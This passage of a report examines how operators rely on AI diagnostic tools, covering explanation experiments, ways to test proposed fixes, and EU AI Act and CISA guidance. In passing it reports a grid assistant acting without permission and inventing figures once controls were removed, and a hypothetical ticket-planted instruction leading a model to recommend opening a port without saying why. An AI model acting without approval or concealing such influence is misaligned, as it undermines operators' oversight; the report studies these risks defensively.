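Sun reports that participants used the verdict in 50 percent of the decisions for which they consulted the evidence and in 64 percent of the others. This may mean that evidence makes people more critical, or that people who already doubt a verdict look for evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

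Every group in Warren and colleagues' study had access to the evidence. Their conclusion that this access enabled people to evaluate the AI's output successfully may be true, but the study did not test it against a group without the evidence. Participants could also choose "more research" without consequence, whereas an operator who chooses it during an outage prolongs the outage.

### The cost of checking

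Explanations in these experiments sometimes raised overreliance and sometimes had no effect. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the answer without doing either. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

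The paper doesn't give a formula for this, but a simple model shows the logic. Suppose a tool is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong fix wastes *L* minutes, checking takes *c* minutes, and diagnosing the fault without the tool takes *d* minutes. Assume also that checking always reveals a mistake, and that the operator then has to diagnose the fault without the tool.

Cost of accepting = p × L

Cost of checking = c + p × d

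Cost of working alone = d

With invented values of p = 0.2 and d = 40, the average costs in minutes are:

| Operator's choice | Wrong fix costs 60 minutes | Wrong fix costs 300 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the diagnosis | 12 | 60 |
| Check it in 2 minutes | 10 | 10 |
| Check it in 15 minutes | 23 | 23 |
| Work alone | 40 | 40 |

If a wrong fix does little harm and checking takes 15 minutes, accepting the diagnosis is the best policy, even though the operator will be wrong one time in five. Checking becomes worthwhile if it takes less time or if a wrong fix does more harm.

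Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. As an explanation, some of them saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Across five studies with 731 people:

- **Harder mazes.** The drawn path made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. It reduced overreliance in the largest ones.
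- **Harder explanations.** Other people got the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to follow. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw it drawn, and about as many as people with no explanation.
- **Obvious errors.** When the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version.
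- **Higher stakes.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

In the remaining study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to read or that came with a harder maze.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar argument from 29 earlier results, comparing people working with an AI to the people alone and the AI alone. People working with the AI did better than both in all five cases where the explanation let them verify the answer. They did so in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three the AI's answer and a confidence score were enough without the explanation. Most of the explanations that failed were feature attributions, such as highlighted words in a review. These can show what influenced the model, but seldom whether its answer was right.

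The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. They classified written reasons for trivia answers differently from written reasons for logic problems, and another reader might have divided the explanations differently.

They say that, for a single decision, whether an explanation helps someone verify the answer matters more than whether it is faithful. They accept that faithful explanations are useful for other purposes, such as debugging a model or learning over time what it can do.

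Checking an explanation can often confirm a recommendation but not refute it. A path drawn through a maze is wrong if it crosses a wall, but another path may lead to the same exit. Likewise, an operator who finds nothing wrong with the exchange-rate dates has refuted the agent's explanation, but the table could still contain a different error.

Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three reachable exits, where people must find the nearest one. They predict that showing people the path to one exit would not help much, because they would still have to measure the paths to the other two, but that showing the shortest path to all three would help. Nobody had tested this prediction when they wrote. Diagnosis often has the same structure, since evidence for one cause may not rule out the others. If the prediction is right, a tool should show its evidence on the main alternatives as well as on the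 cause it suggests.

### Results that do not fit the argument

Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that drawn paths would also reduce overreliance in medium-sized mazes, but the paths did not. This result fits poorly with the argument that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier. The researchers suggest that those mazes were still too easy, but they had no independent way to tell in advance how hard a maze needed to be for the paths to help.

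The contradictory explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues are a bigger difficulty for the idea that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier. It is easy to see that 213 million is not two-thirds of 430 million, and participants had no easy way to find the answer themselves, yet they still agreed with about 70 percent of the wrong answers that came with a contradiction. The explanations that Warren and colleagues used pointed to the relevant passages, which should also have made checking easier, but overreliance stayed about the same. However, the documents were short, so the explanations could not save much effort.

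An easy check probably does little good if nobody notices a reason to make it. The blue path may have worked so well because it removed the need to notice anything. Tools for operators could likewise highlight problems that ordinary code can detect, such as a query that returned no rows or a runbook written for another version. Mistakes such as a wrong inference from good data would still go unmarked, because code has no way of detecting them.

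### Misreading a model's reasoning

Some tools also show the model's chain of thought, and a reader may try to infer from it which observation led to the diagnosis. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They took DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen3-32B's written reasoning on school mathematics problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it depended on the removed one.

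Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a sentence from the reasoning and chose which of four earlier sentences it depended on. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant scored 48 percent. People with a background in science or engineering did no better than others, and neither did frequent users of AI. Spending longer on a question did not help. On questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40 percent of the time.

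In one example, a boy runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the earlier sentence that gives the distance did not change that statement, although a reader would naturally trace it to that sentence. The model did write something else after the removal of "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

This example also shows a limit of the test. After the researchers removed the distance from the reasoning, the model could still read it in the original problem, much as it could read a second copy of a runbook. The reader was right that the sentence depends on the distance, and wrong only about what prompted the model to write it at that point. The model might also have stated the distance one sentence later. The results therefore do not show that people misunderstand the logic of a solution.

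The results show that people cannot reliably tell from the text what made the model write a given sentence. Scores ranged from 38 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 21 percent for Qwen3-32B. The second score is below chance, so the natural reading of that model's text was often wrong. Suppose an agent mentions a timeout, a full disk and a recent release in its reasoning, then blames the disk. An operator can check each of these against the live system, but should not conclude from the order or emphasis of the text that the disk reading led the agent to its conclusion. This difficulty would remain even if the text left nothing out, so it adds to the problem of unfaithful explanations.

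### How far this applies to engineers

Researchers recruited nearly all these participants online from the general public. They answered trivia, judged news claims or solved mazes, and their mistakes had no practical consequences. Controlled experiments on professional operators seem to be rare. The closest evidence comes mostly from security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's systems for attacks, and much of it consists of interviews and small studies.

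*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study in which security analysts made limited use of an explainable AI tool deployed at their workplace, and the tool did not make them more accurate. It also cites Rastogi and colleagues, who found that general-purpose explanation methods often fail analysts under pressure because those analysts need short explanations they can act on.

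Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its own product, Security Copilot, with 149 novice analysts. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that the assistant made them about 26 percent faster and 7 percent more accurate. The trial measured the value of having an assistant, but not which parts of the display helped analysts catch its mistakes. Microsoft also had an interest in a good result.

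*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, found that summaries a model wrote by itself often left out critical details or got facts wrong. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 practitioners, those who delegated more to language models worried less about false alarms and more about missing real attacks because they relied too heavily on the models.

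Studies of software developers have mostly collected their opinions. In *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (2025), about 81 percent of developers' ratings expressed confidence in a model's diagnosis of why an automated build had failed. Such ratings are weak evidence that people can tell good diagnoses from bad ones. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how well an explanation without sources justified its answer, and the average rating was 5.51 out of 7 for wrong answers and 5.52 for right ones.

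**Expertise** should help in some ways. Fok and Weld note that people can verify an answer only if they know what a correct one looks like, and an experienced engineer may see at once that a command searches the wrong image store. Engineers can also query the live system, while Theta's users had only the links. But knowing the subject doesn't mean knowing how to interpret a model, and a technical background made no difference in the test by Levy and colleagues.

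Time pressure probably makes matters worse. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people short of time or knowledge relied more on superficial qualities of an explanation. None of these experiments varied how much time people had. Warren and colleagues set a five-minute limit, but it was the same for everyone.

**High stakes** give people more reason to check a recommendation, but they also make the delay from checking more harmful. The maze players were more careful when a correct answer earned more. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues report that engineers at Huawei were at first reluctant to act on the model's summaries during outages, but every minute they spend checking prolongs the outage.

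A company could force engineers to slow down, for example by making them wait before the explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which measures like this led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a team that chooses a display by asking engineers which they prefer may pick one that works less well.

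It would be better to measure what engineers do. A team could replay past incidents, including some the tool misdiagnosed, and give every engineer the same few minutes to accept or reject each diagnosis. Half the engineers would see the query results beside each claim, and half would see only the written explanation. The team could then count how many right and wrong diagnoses each group accepted. Engineers who know they are in a drill will be more suspicious than usual, so they would probably accept fewer wrong diagnoses than they would in a real outage.

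## Testing the proposed action before carrying it out

An engineer who has confirmed a diagnosis still has to decide whether the proposed fix will work. In the revenue case, suppose the tool correctly finds that the exchange rates carry the wrong dates, and recommends moving every date in the table back by one day. That advice depends on four further claims:

- **The command is valid here.** The database accepts it in this form, from this user.
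- **Its preconditions hold.** Every row has slipped, and not only those added since last week's release.
- **The team knows its side effects.** Another report may already compensate for the slip, in which case the fix would break it.
- **Someone can undo it.** The team has a copy of the table from before the change.

The evidence for the diagnosis may not settle any of these. Engineers have several ways to test a change before they rely on it.

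| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the diff | The current and proposed text | The lines that would change | Effects on the rest of the system |
| Dry run | The command, marked as a trial | Errors, and often a list of changes | An accepted command with the wrong effect |
| Formal check | Every device's configuration and a list of policies | The policies that would fail | Policies nobody wrote down, and errors in the checker |
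| Simulation | A model of the system, its current state and the action | The predicted state afterwards | Differences between the model and the real system |
| Limited rollout | The change, on a small part of the live system | Errors and delays in that part | Rare or late failures |

None of these tests needs any information about the language model. They work in the same way on a fix that an engineer wrote.

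### Reading the change and trying a dry run

A diff can quickly reveal an obvious mistake, such as the wrong host name, but a small diff can have a large effect. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) planted faults in computer-generated network configurations. The faults altered 0.44 percent of the configuration lines on average, but changed 6.8 percent of the networks' forwarding properties, such as which routers could reach which destinations. In the worst case, they changed almost half of these properties.

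Comparing a change with a known correct solution is not much better. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had agents configure emulated networks, then measured how closely the text of the changes matched a reference solution and whether the network behaved as required. Three of the agents had almost the same text score (0.68 to 0.69) but completed 23, 42 and 74 percent of the tasks.

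In a dry run, software processes a command without carrying it out, which catches spelling mistakes, missing permissions and settings that the software does not recognise. Kubernetes, the system that ARGUS monitors, offers dry runs. However, a dry run would normally accept the name of an image that does not exist, because Kubernetes looks for the image only when it starts the program.

*An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) suggests how many errors a syntax check can miss. Only a third of the model's network configurations had valid syntax at first. When a checker sent the errors back, the model corrected 87.5 percent of the rest within five attempts. Of the configurations that passed the check, 23 percent still failed to deploy without errors.

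A change may deploy successfully and still not do what the operator wanted. In the NetConfArena tests, devices rejected only 2 percent of the best agent's actions, but its final network failed at least one test in 14.8 percent of tasks. In one failure, an agent had to combine several routes into a summary under the routing protocol RIP. Its workaround, which suits other protocols, produced no summary and disturbed settings that the network needed.

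### Checking a network configuration against policies

A formal check calculates what a network would do with a proposed configuration. Batfish, a widely used open-source tool, reads the configuration of every router, calculates which routes they would choose, and tests whether the result satisfies the operator's policies. Batfish's *Test drive network change MOPs without a lab* (2021) describes the procedure in the commercial version. The engineer enters the planned commands, and the tool flags invalid ones. The engineer then specifies tests, such as checking that a route is absent before the change and present after it.

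Protogeros and colleagues used Batfish to measure how well language models repair networks. They generated 231 faulty networks with 20 to 754 routers and between one and eight faults each. By analysing the healthy version of each network, they obtained a list of policies of four kinds:

- **Reachability:** traffic from a router can reach a destination.
- **Isolation:** traffic from a router cannot reach a destination.
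- **Waypointing:** traffic always passes through a given router.
- **Load balancing:** traffic spreads over a given number of paths.

Each model received the faulty configurations, the network layout and the violated policies, and proposed a repair. Batfish then checked the repaired network, which gave two scores:

Fix score = restored / (restored + still broken + newly broken)

Regression rate = newly broken / (restored + still broken + newly broken)

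If a fault breaks ten policies and the repair restores eight but breaks two others, the fix score is 8/12 (67 percent) and the regression rate is 2/12 (17 percent). A repair counts as complete only if it restores every policy and breaks none.

| Model | Diagnosis score | Fix score | Regression rate | Complete repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.8 | 57.8 | 8.6 | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.2 | 55.4 | 11.3 | 24.2% |
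| Claude 4.5 Opus | 64.1 | 44.2 | 3.5 | 24.3% |

Newer models have replaced all three. The gap between diagnosis and repair also overstates how often a correct diagnosis led to a bad fix, because 150 of the networks had at least two faults, and a diagnosis that finds three out of four can score well even though the repair will be incomplete. But Protogeros and colleagues also found cases where a model identified the faults accurately and still repaired them badly.

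Claude made nearly as many complete repairs as GPT-5.2 and had less than half its regression rate. An operator might well prefer Claude, because a partial repair that breaks nothing else is easier to build on.

A formal check covers only the policies on its list. An operator can derive a list from the last configuration that worked, as the benchmark did from the healthy network, but the list would preserve any mistakes in that configuration. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass all of NetConfArena's tests and still leak routes or break a connection that no test covers. The order of changes also matters. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, point out that routers do not all update at once, so a network can lose traffic during a change even if the configurations before and after are both correct.

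The checker may also be wrong about how the routers behave. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google, describes a test of Batfish on 1,500 configurations from production routers. Every one failed at the reading stage because it used features that Batfish did not support. In a test with three routers, Batfish reported that one could not reach its neighbour, although the manufacturer's own software connected them. Batfish had ignored an address because it expected the configuration lines in a different order.

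Krentsel and colleagues propose running the manufacturers' software on ordinary servers and applying Batfish's policy checks to the routes it produces. A copy of a 30-router section of their network took 12 to 17 minutes to start and about three minutes to settle, so an operator could use it during an outage if it was already running. This method would miss hardware faults and some problems that depend on timing.

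### Simulating a fix for a power grid or plant

In a power grid, the usual test is a power-flow calculation. The engineer enters the grid's layout, the current supply and demand, and the proposed action. The software then calculates the voltage at each point and the load on each line. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a 2026 tutorial, uses two common limits. Voltages must stay within 5 percent of their nominal value, and no line may carry more than its capacity.

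Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and are now carrying 70 each. A model recommends switching one off because its equipment is overheating. The diagnosis may be correct, but a simulation would show the other line carrying 140 megawatts, which is over its limit. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a system that tests for this kind of harm by applying the model's plan to a copy of the grid and checking for new violations as well as the original ones.

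*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tests a control-room assistant on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. A digital twin is a computer model that receives measurements from the real system. The language model can only choose analyses from an approved list and set their inputs. Ordinary code runs the analyses and fills in every number the operator sees. Any action with side effects requires the operator's approval before it is carried out.

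The assistant completed its task in 93.7 percent of 590 runs, and the controls held in all of them. The controls added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. When the researchers removed them, the same model acted without permission in all 45 runs that required approval, and the simulations supported the numbers in only 39.2 percent of its answers.

These results show that code can stop a model from inventing simulation results or acting without permission. The 93.7 percent measures success on benchmark tasks, so the results do not show how often a fix that passed the simulation would have worked on the real grid. Mylonas and colleagues also did not test whether operators approve the right actions.

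Researchers have tried the same approach in process plants. In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) used a simulated mixing unit to check a model's responses to a clogged pipe. The model found effective responses after a few further prompts. Because a plant keeps running while software tests a plan, *From Detection to Action* (2026) adds a time limit. If no plan has passed by then, a safety system takes control.

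### Limited rollouts

A limited rollout applies a change to a small part of the live system and extends it in stages if that part keeps working properly. This method doesn't depend on a simulator's accuracy, but the checks at each stage can miss a failure that comes later.

*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how, on October 29, 2025, faulty configuration data spread through a Microsoft service that directs web traffic to customers' applications. The data passed the health checks at every stage because it caused a crash only later, during a background clean-up task. By then it had gone worldwide, and the system had saved it as the "last known good" configuration, which automatic rollback relies on. Servers took about 4.5 hours to reload their configurations, and the outage lasted nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ (2025). Microsoft does not attribute the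 change to AI, but a model's fix could also pass every check and cause a crash later.

Earlier that month, the same safeguards had blocked a different faulty change, but engineers bypassed them during a manual clean-up and caused an outage in parts of Europe and Africa. Tiwari and colleagues report that no change can now skip the stages, and that the servers finish processing each change before the next stage begins. These and other precautions at first lengthened a rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45, a long wait for an operator whose customers cannot place orders.

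A trial on a small part of the system is also unlikely to catch rare failures. If a fix breaks one request in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 requests has about a 10 percent chance of including a failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). The team would need about 30,000 requests for a 95 percent chance.

### Actions that someone can undo

Rollback resolved 15.2 percent of the incidents in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), but reversing a command does not always reverse its effects. In the queue example, an operator can restart the consumer at any time but cannot recover orders that the queue has already deleted.

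Some tools therefore treat permanent actions differently. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security system that can end a suspicious session by itself but needs a person's permission to wipe data. The system must also write a script to reverse each action it proposes. A team should test that script along with the fix.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, combine reversibility with simulation in a system called GuardedAct. A language model proposes actions of five fixed types for a faulty cloud application. A simulator replays the last five minutes of telemetry on simplified copies of the services, and estimates how much each action would slow or break them. GuardedAct then calculates a score:

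Rollback confidence = 1 − (D / D_max) × (1 − r)

Here D is the predicted damage, D_max is the largest predicted damage among the proposed actions, and r is how easily someone can undo that type of action, on a scale from 0 to 1. By default, actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically and the others go to a person. The last column of the table is calculated with the formula.

| Action | r | Runs automatically if D is at most |
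|---|---|---|
| Roll back a configuration | 0.90 | Any amount |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% of D_max |
| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 57% of D_max |
| Drain a service of traffic | 0.20 | 50% of D_max |
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 44% of D_max |

A configuration rollback always passes the rule, however much damage the simulator predicts, even though Microsoft's outage shows that the saved configuration may be faulty. The rule also compares actions only with one another, so if all of them are dangerous, the least dangerous may still run.

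In 500 trials with five kinds of fault, running the model's fixes directly harmed 25.6 percent of the services that had been healthy, compared with 5.2 percent under GuardedAct. The simulation added about eight seconds per action. Limiting the model to the five types of action, without simulation, was alone enough to reduce the figure to 14.2 percent. GuardedAct also sent 35 percent of actions to a person, so the improvement is not due to the software alone.

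Cai and colleagues tested only one small application, and they acknowledge that an action can look harmless in the simulator and run automatically even though it targets the wrong service. Still, few studies test as much of the process. Bilal and colleagues reviewed 13 operational systems in work published up to August 2026 and found that none had been evaluated on the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. GuardedAct, published the following month, covers all four steps.

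### Deciding whether to act or test first

Suppose a fix has probability *p* of being right, and that it saves *B* minutes if right and loses *C* minutes if wrong.

Expected value of acting = p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive only if:

p > C / (B + C)

With B = 30 and C = 90, the threshold is 90/120 = 0.75. If *p* is 0.7, acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 90 = −6 minutes. The operator should not act yet, even though the fix is probably right.

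Suppose a five-minute test catches 80 percent of wrong fixes and never rejects a right one. If a fix fails, the operator drops it and loses only five minutes.

Expected value of testing first = 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 90 − 5 = 21 − 5.4 − 5 = 10.6 minutes

After passing the test, a fix has a 92 percent chance of being right (0.70 / 0.76). With these figures, testing is the best choice when *p* is between about 48 and 93 percent. Above that range the test takes more time than it saves, and below it the operator should look for another fix.

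*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) similarly argues that automated tools should decide whether to act, gather evidence, call a person or do nothing, not just which fix looks best.

*p* is hard to estimate. A model's stated confidence is often poorly calibrated, so a team's record of how often similar fixes worked is a better guide. The 80 percent is uncertain too. Two tests that each catch 80 percent of wrong fixes would together catch 96 percent if their mistakes were independent, but a simulator and a formal checker that use the same outdated network map will miss some of the same faults.

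Irreversible actions raise C. If the team would need 3,000 minutes to rebuild data lost to a wrong fix, the threshold rises to 99 percent. The fix that passed the test has only a 92 percent chance of being right, so the operator should not carry it out. With *p* at 0.7, the test would have to catch over 98 percent of wrong fixes to make the plan worthwhile.

### What an explanation adds

An explanation is most useful when these tests miss a problem. Suppose a program crashes every ten days because it slowly uses up memory, and a model recommends restarting it. The restart passes every test, and the program then runs well for a week. If the model explains that the restart will clear a stuck connection, the operator can look for that connection. An operator who finds none would have reason to doubt that the fix will last.

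For an irreversible action, such as deleting old files to free disk space, the explanation may list the programs that, according to the model, use those files. The operator can check each program before deleting anything. Likewise, if a plan for the grid relies on a backup line, the operator can check that the simulator has the line's current capacity.

None of these checks requires the explanation to be faithful, but a faithful explanation could reveal a bad reason for a fix that passes every test. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a ticket, and the model follows it by recommending that the operator open a network port. A formal check will pass the change if no policy forbids it. An operator who knew that the idea came from the ticket would not go ahead, but the model may not mention it.

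## What laws and official guidance say operators must be told

A company that buys a diagnostic tool can ask the supplier for query records, test results or explanations, and in some cases the law requires the supplier to provide them. The most detailed law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which places its main duties on *high-risk* systems. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. An operator normally works for the deployer.

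Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The duties for critical infrastructure were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties for AI safety components in products such as lifts start on 2 August 2028. These amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

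A tool already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside a tool counts as a significant change.

### Which tools count as high-risk

The Act covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Digital Omnibus defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or user assistance do not qualify.

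An agent that investigates a wrong revenue figure is therefore not high-risk. ARGUS, which diagnoses crashed programs, would normally fall outside the definition too, even in a data centre that counts as critical infrastructure.

The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) help show which systems count as high-risk. They include a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft covers only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and excludes tools that only inform people, optimise performance or provide cybersecurity. The guidelines predate the new definition and are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

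A harder case is a tool that recommends switching off an overheating line in a power grid. It is a safety component if the provider sells it to prevent fires. A tool sold to reduce energy losses may fall outside the definition, unless a malfunction would endanger people. An operator who reviews every recommendation might catch a dangerous one, but the amended text does not settle whether this review keeps the tool outside the definition. Because the provider decides the tool's intended purpose, its description of the product will strongly influence what operators are entitled to receive.

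The Act makes an exception for some listed systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision. Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft, a system that produces a specific recommendation cannot use this exception, so calling such a tool "advisory" does not exempt it.

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products to which the Act's detailed duties do not apply directly. An AI safety component in a machine can therefore be high-risk without being directly subject to those duties.

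Companies that use other tools have much lighter duties. They must take steps to help their staff understand AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A footer like the one on the tool's answer at Meta would meet this requirement.

### What the Act requires for high-risk systems

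The amendments left four articles unchanged that matter most to operators.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that providers and deployers can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use, but not for infrastructure. An infrastructure log without the text of each query might therefore comply, although an operator could not use it to rerun the agent's checks.

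**Information for deployers (Article 13).** Deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and how to collect and read the logs. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose tool lacks this ability could argue that the requirement does not apply. The instructions cover the tool in general, so an operator would not learn from them which evidence supports a particular diagnosis.

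**Human oversight (Article 14).** The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on the system, particularly when it gives recommendations. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since some of the analysts Gu and colleagues had warned still approved faulty work.

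Article 26 requires a company that deploys a high-risk AI system to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and suspend its use if a risk appears (Steptoe, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems*, 2024). The company must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months (INNOQ, *Article 26*). If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant to the system's purpose. This duty could arguably cover runbooks, in which case a company that supplies outdated ones would share responsibility for the resulting bad advice.

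### What the supplier of a closed model must hand over

The provider of a diagnostic tool often pays another company for access to a language model. Under Article 25, the two must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus allows regulators to fine companies that breach this duty. The duty also applies to suppliers of general-purpose models, even if they release the weights for free.

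A utility can also become the provider if it turns a general assistant into a safety component. The assistant's original provider must then share technical documentation, known limitations and ways the assistant can fail, and give access for testing. It does not have to do this if it has clearly specified, for example in the terms of sale, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The utility could then be responsible for a system it cannot properly document.

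A cooperative supplier could meet these duties without publishing a model's weights, because software around the model can write the logs and the provider can measure accuracy by testing the whole tool. The duty to help depends on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and no current method can fully explain how a large model reached a diagnosis. The Act requires the information that people need to interpret an output, which is a lower standard than a faithful explanation.

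### The right to an explanation does not cover operators

Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. If that person considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. For example, someone refused a bank loan might use this right.

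An engineer deciding whether to restart a service does not have this right to an explanation, because the decision is not about the engineer. The article also excludes critical infrastructure, so a household that lost power because an operator followed a tool's advice could not use the right either. Where the right does apply, the deployer must explain its decision and the system's part in it, but may not have to explain how the model works internally.

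### Guidance for industrial systems

Official guidance for industrial operators is more practical but voluntary. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and partners, 2025) comes from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre. Operational technology means systems that control physical processes, such as dams, water treatment works and traffic signals.

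The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can invent plausible but false information. They expect companies to use language models mostly on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant, and to use simpler predictive models closer to the equipment.

The agencies want operators to request clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output, and to explore tools that make its decisions easier to understand. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether current explanation methods are good enough for operational technology. A supplier could easily meet the documentation request by having a language model explain its own output, but the explanation may sound plausible without accurately describing how the model produced that output.

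CISA and its partners say companies should train staff to check the system's output against other sources, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. They also want operators to know the ratio of false alarms to real faults. In an invented example, a tool checks 10,000 pump readings, ten of which show a real fault. It detects nine of the faults and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the healthy readings, so about 100 of its 109 alarms are false.

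Share of alarms that are real = 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8 percent

The tool classifies 99 percent of readings correctly, and its provider could truthfully state that figure in the instructions. But an operator who acted on every alarm would be wrong about 11 times out of 12.

**Disclosure by vendors.** Contracts should require vendors to describe the AI features in their products, list the software components and state where the models run. Vendors should also tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. This warning is especially useful because a vendor may see the same mistake at several sites before any one customer recognises a pattern. Customers should also ask whether the product can work on their own premises, because a product that uses a closed model running only on its developer's servers may not.

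Companies can put an AI system's recommendations through the process they already use to approve changes, and should limit how far the system can control equipment without a person involved. They should log its inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, so that an investigator can tell whether a command came from the AI system or from an engineer.

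The table compares these rules and recommendations.

| Source | Supporting evidence | Explanation of the model | Logs | Could a closed model's supplier comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Not required | Not required | Required, with no detailed list for infrastructure | Yes, because other software can write the logs |
| Article 13 | General accuracy figures, but no evidence for each recommendation | A description of any explanation features | Instructions for using them | Yes, if it helps the provider test the tool |
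| Article 14 | Not specified | Enough to interpret the output | Not required | Yes, mostly through the design of the tool |
| Article 26 | Relevant input data, where the deployer controls it | Not required | Kept for at least six months | The duty falls on the deployer, which needs access to the logs |
| Article 86 | Main elements of the decision | The system's role in the decision | Not required | Yes, but the article excludes infrastructure |
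| CISA and partners | Checks against other sensors | Recommended, with doubts about current methods | Inputs, outputs and times | Mostly, but it cannot guarantee faithful reasons |

### Turning a duty into a test

A team cannot test whether a tool is "sufficiently transparent" until it decides what an operator should be able to see or do. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, offer a method for writing such requirements. They drew possible quality criteria from published research and interviews with three developers, then asked 20 practitioners to rank them. The resulting guideline has ten properties, each with an instruction for writers. Four are particularly relevant here:

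- **Unambiguity.** Use precise terms and avoid words such as "appropriate", which is close to the wording of Article 13.
- **Singularity.** Put only one condition in each requirement.
- **Completeness.** State who acts, what triggers the action, what the system does and what should result.
- **Verifiability.** Include a measurable criterion.

One requirement from their study shows the problem with omitting these details. It called for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand", and suggested tooltips and clear error messages. It did not specify which parts of the interface were confusing, when the explanations should appear, or how to check that they worked. Developers gave it the lowest rating for ease of implementation.

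Applied to an operator's tool, the method might replace the general duty of transparency with requirements like these. The thresholds are invented.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
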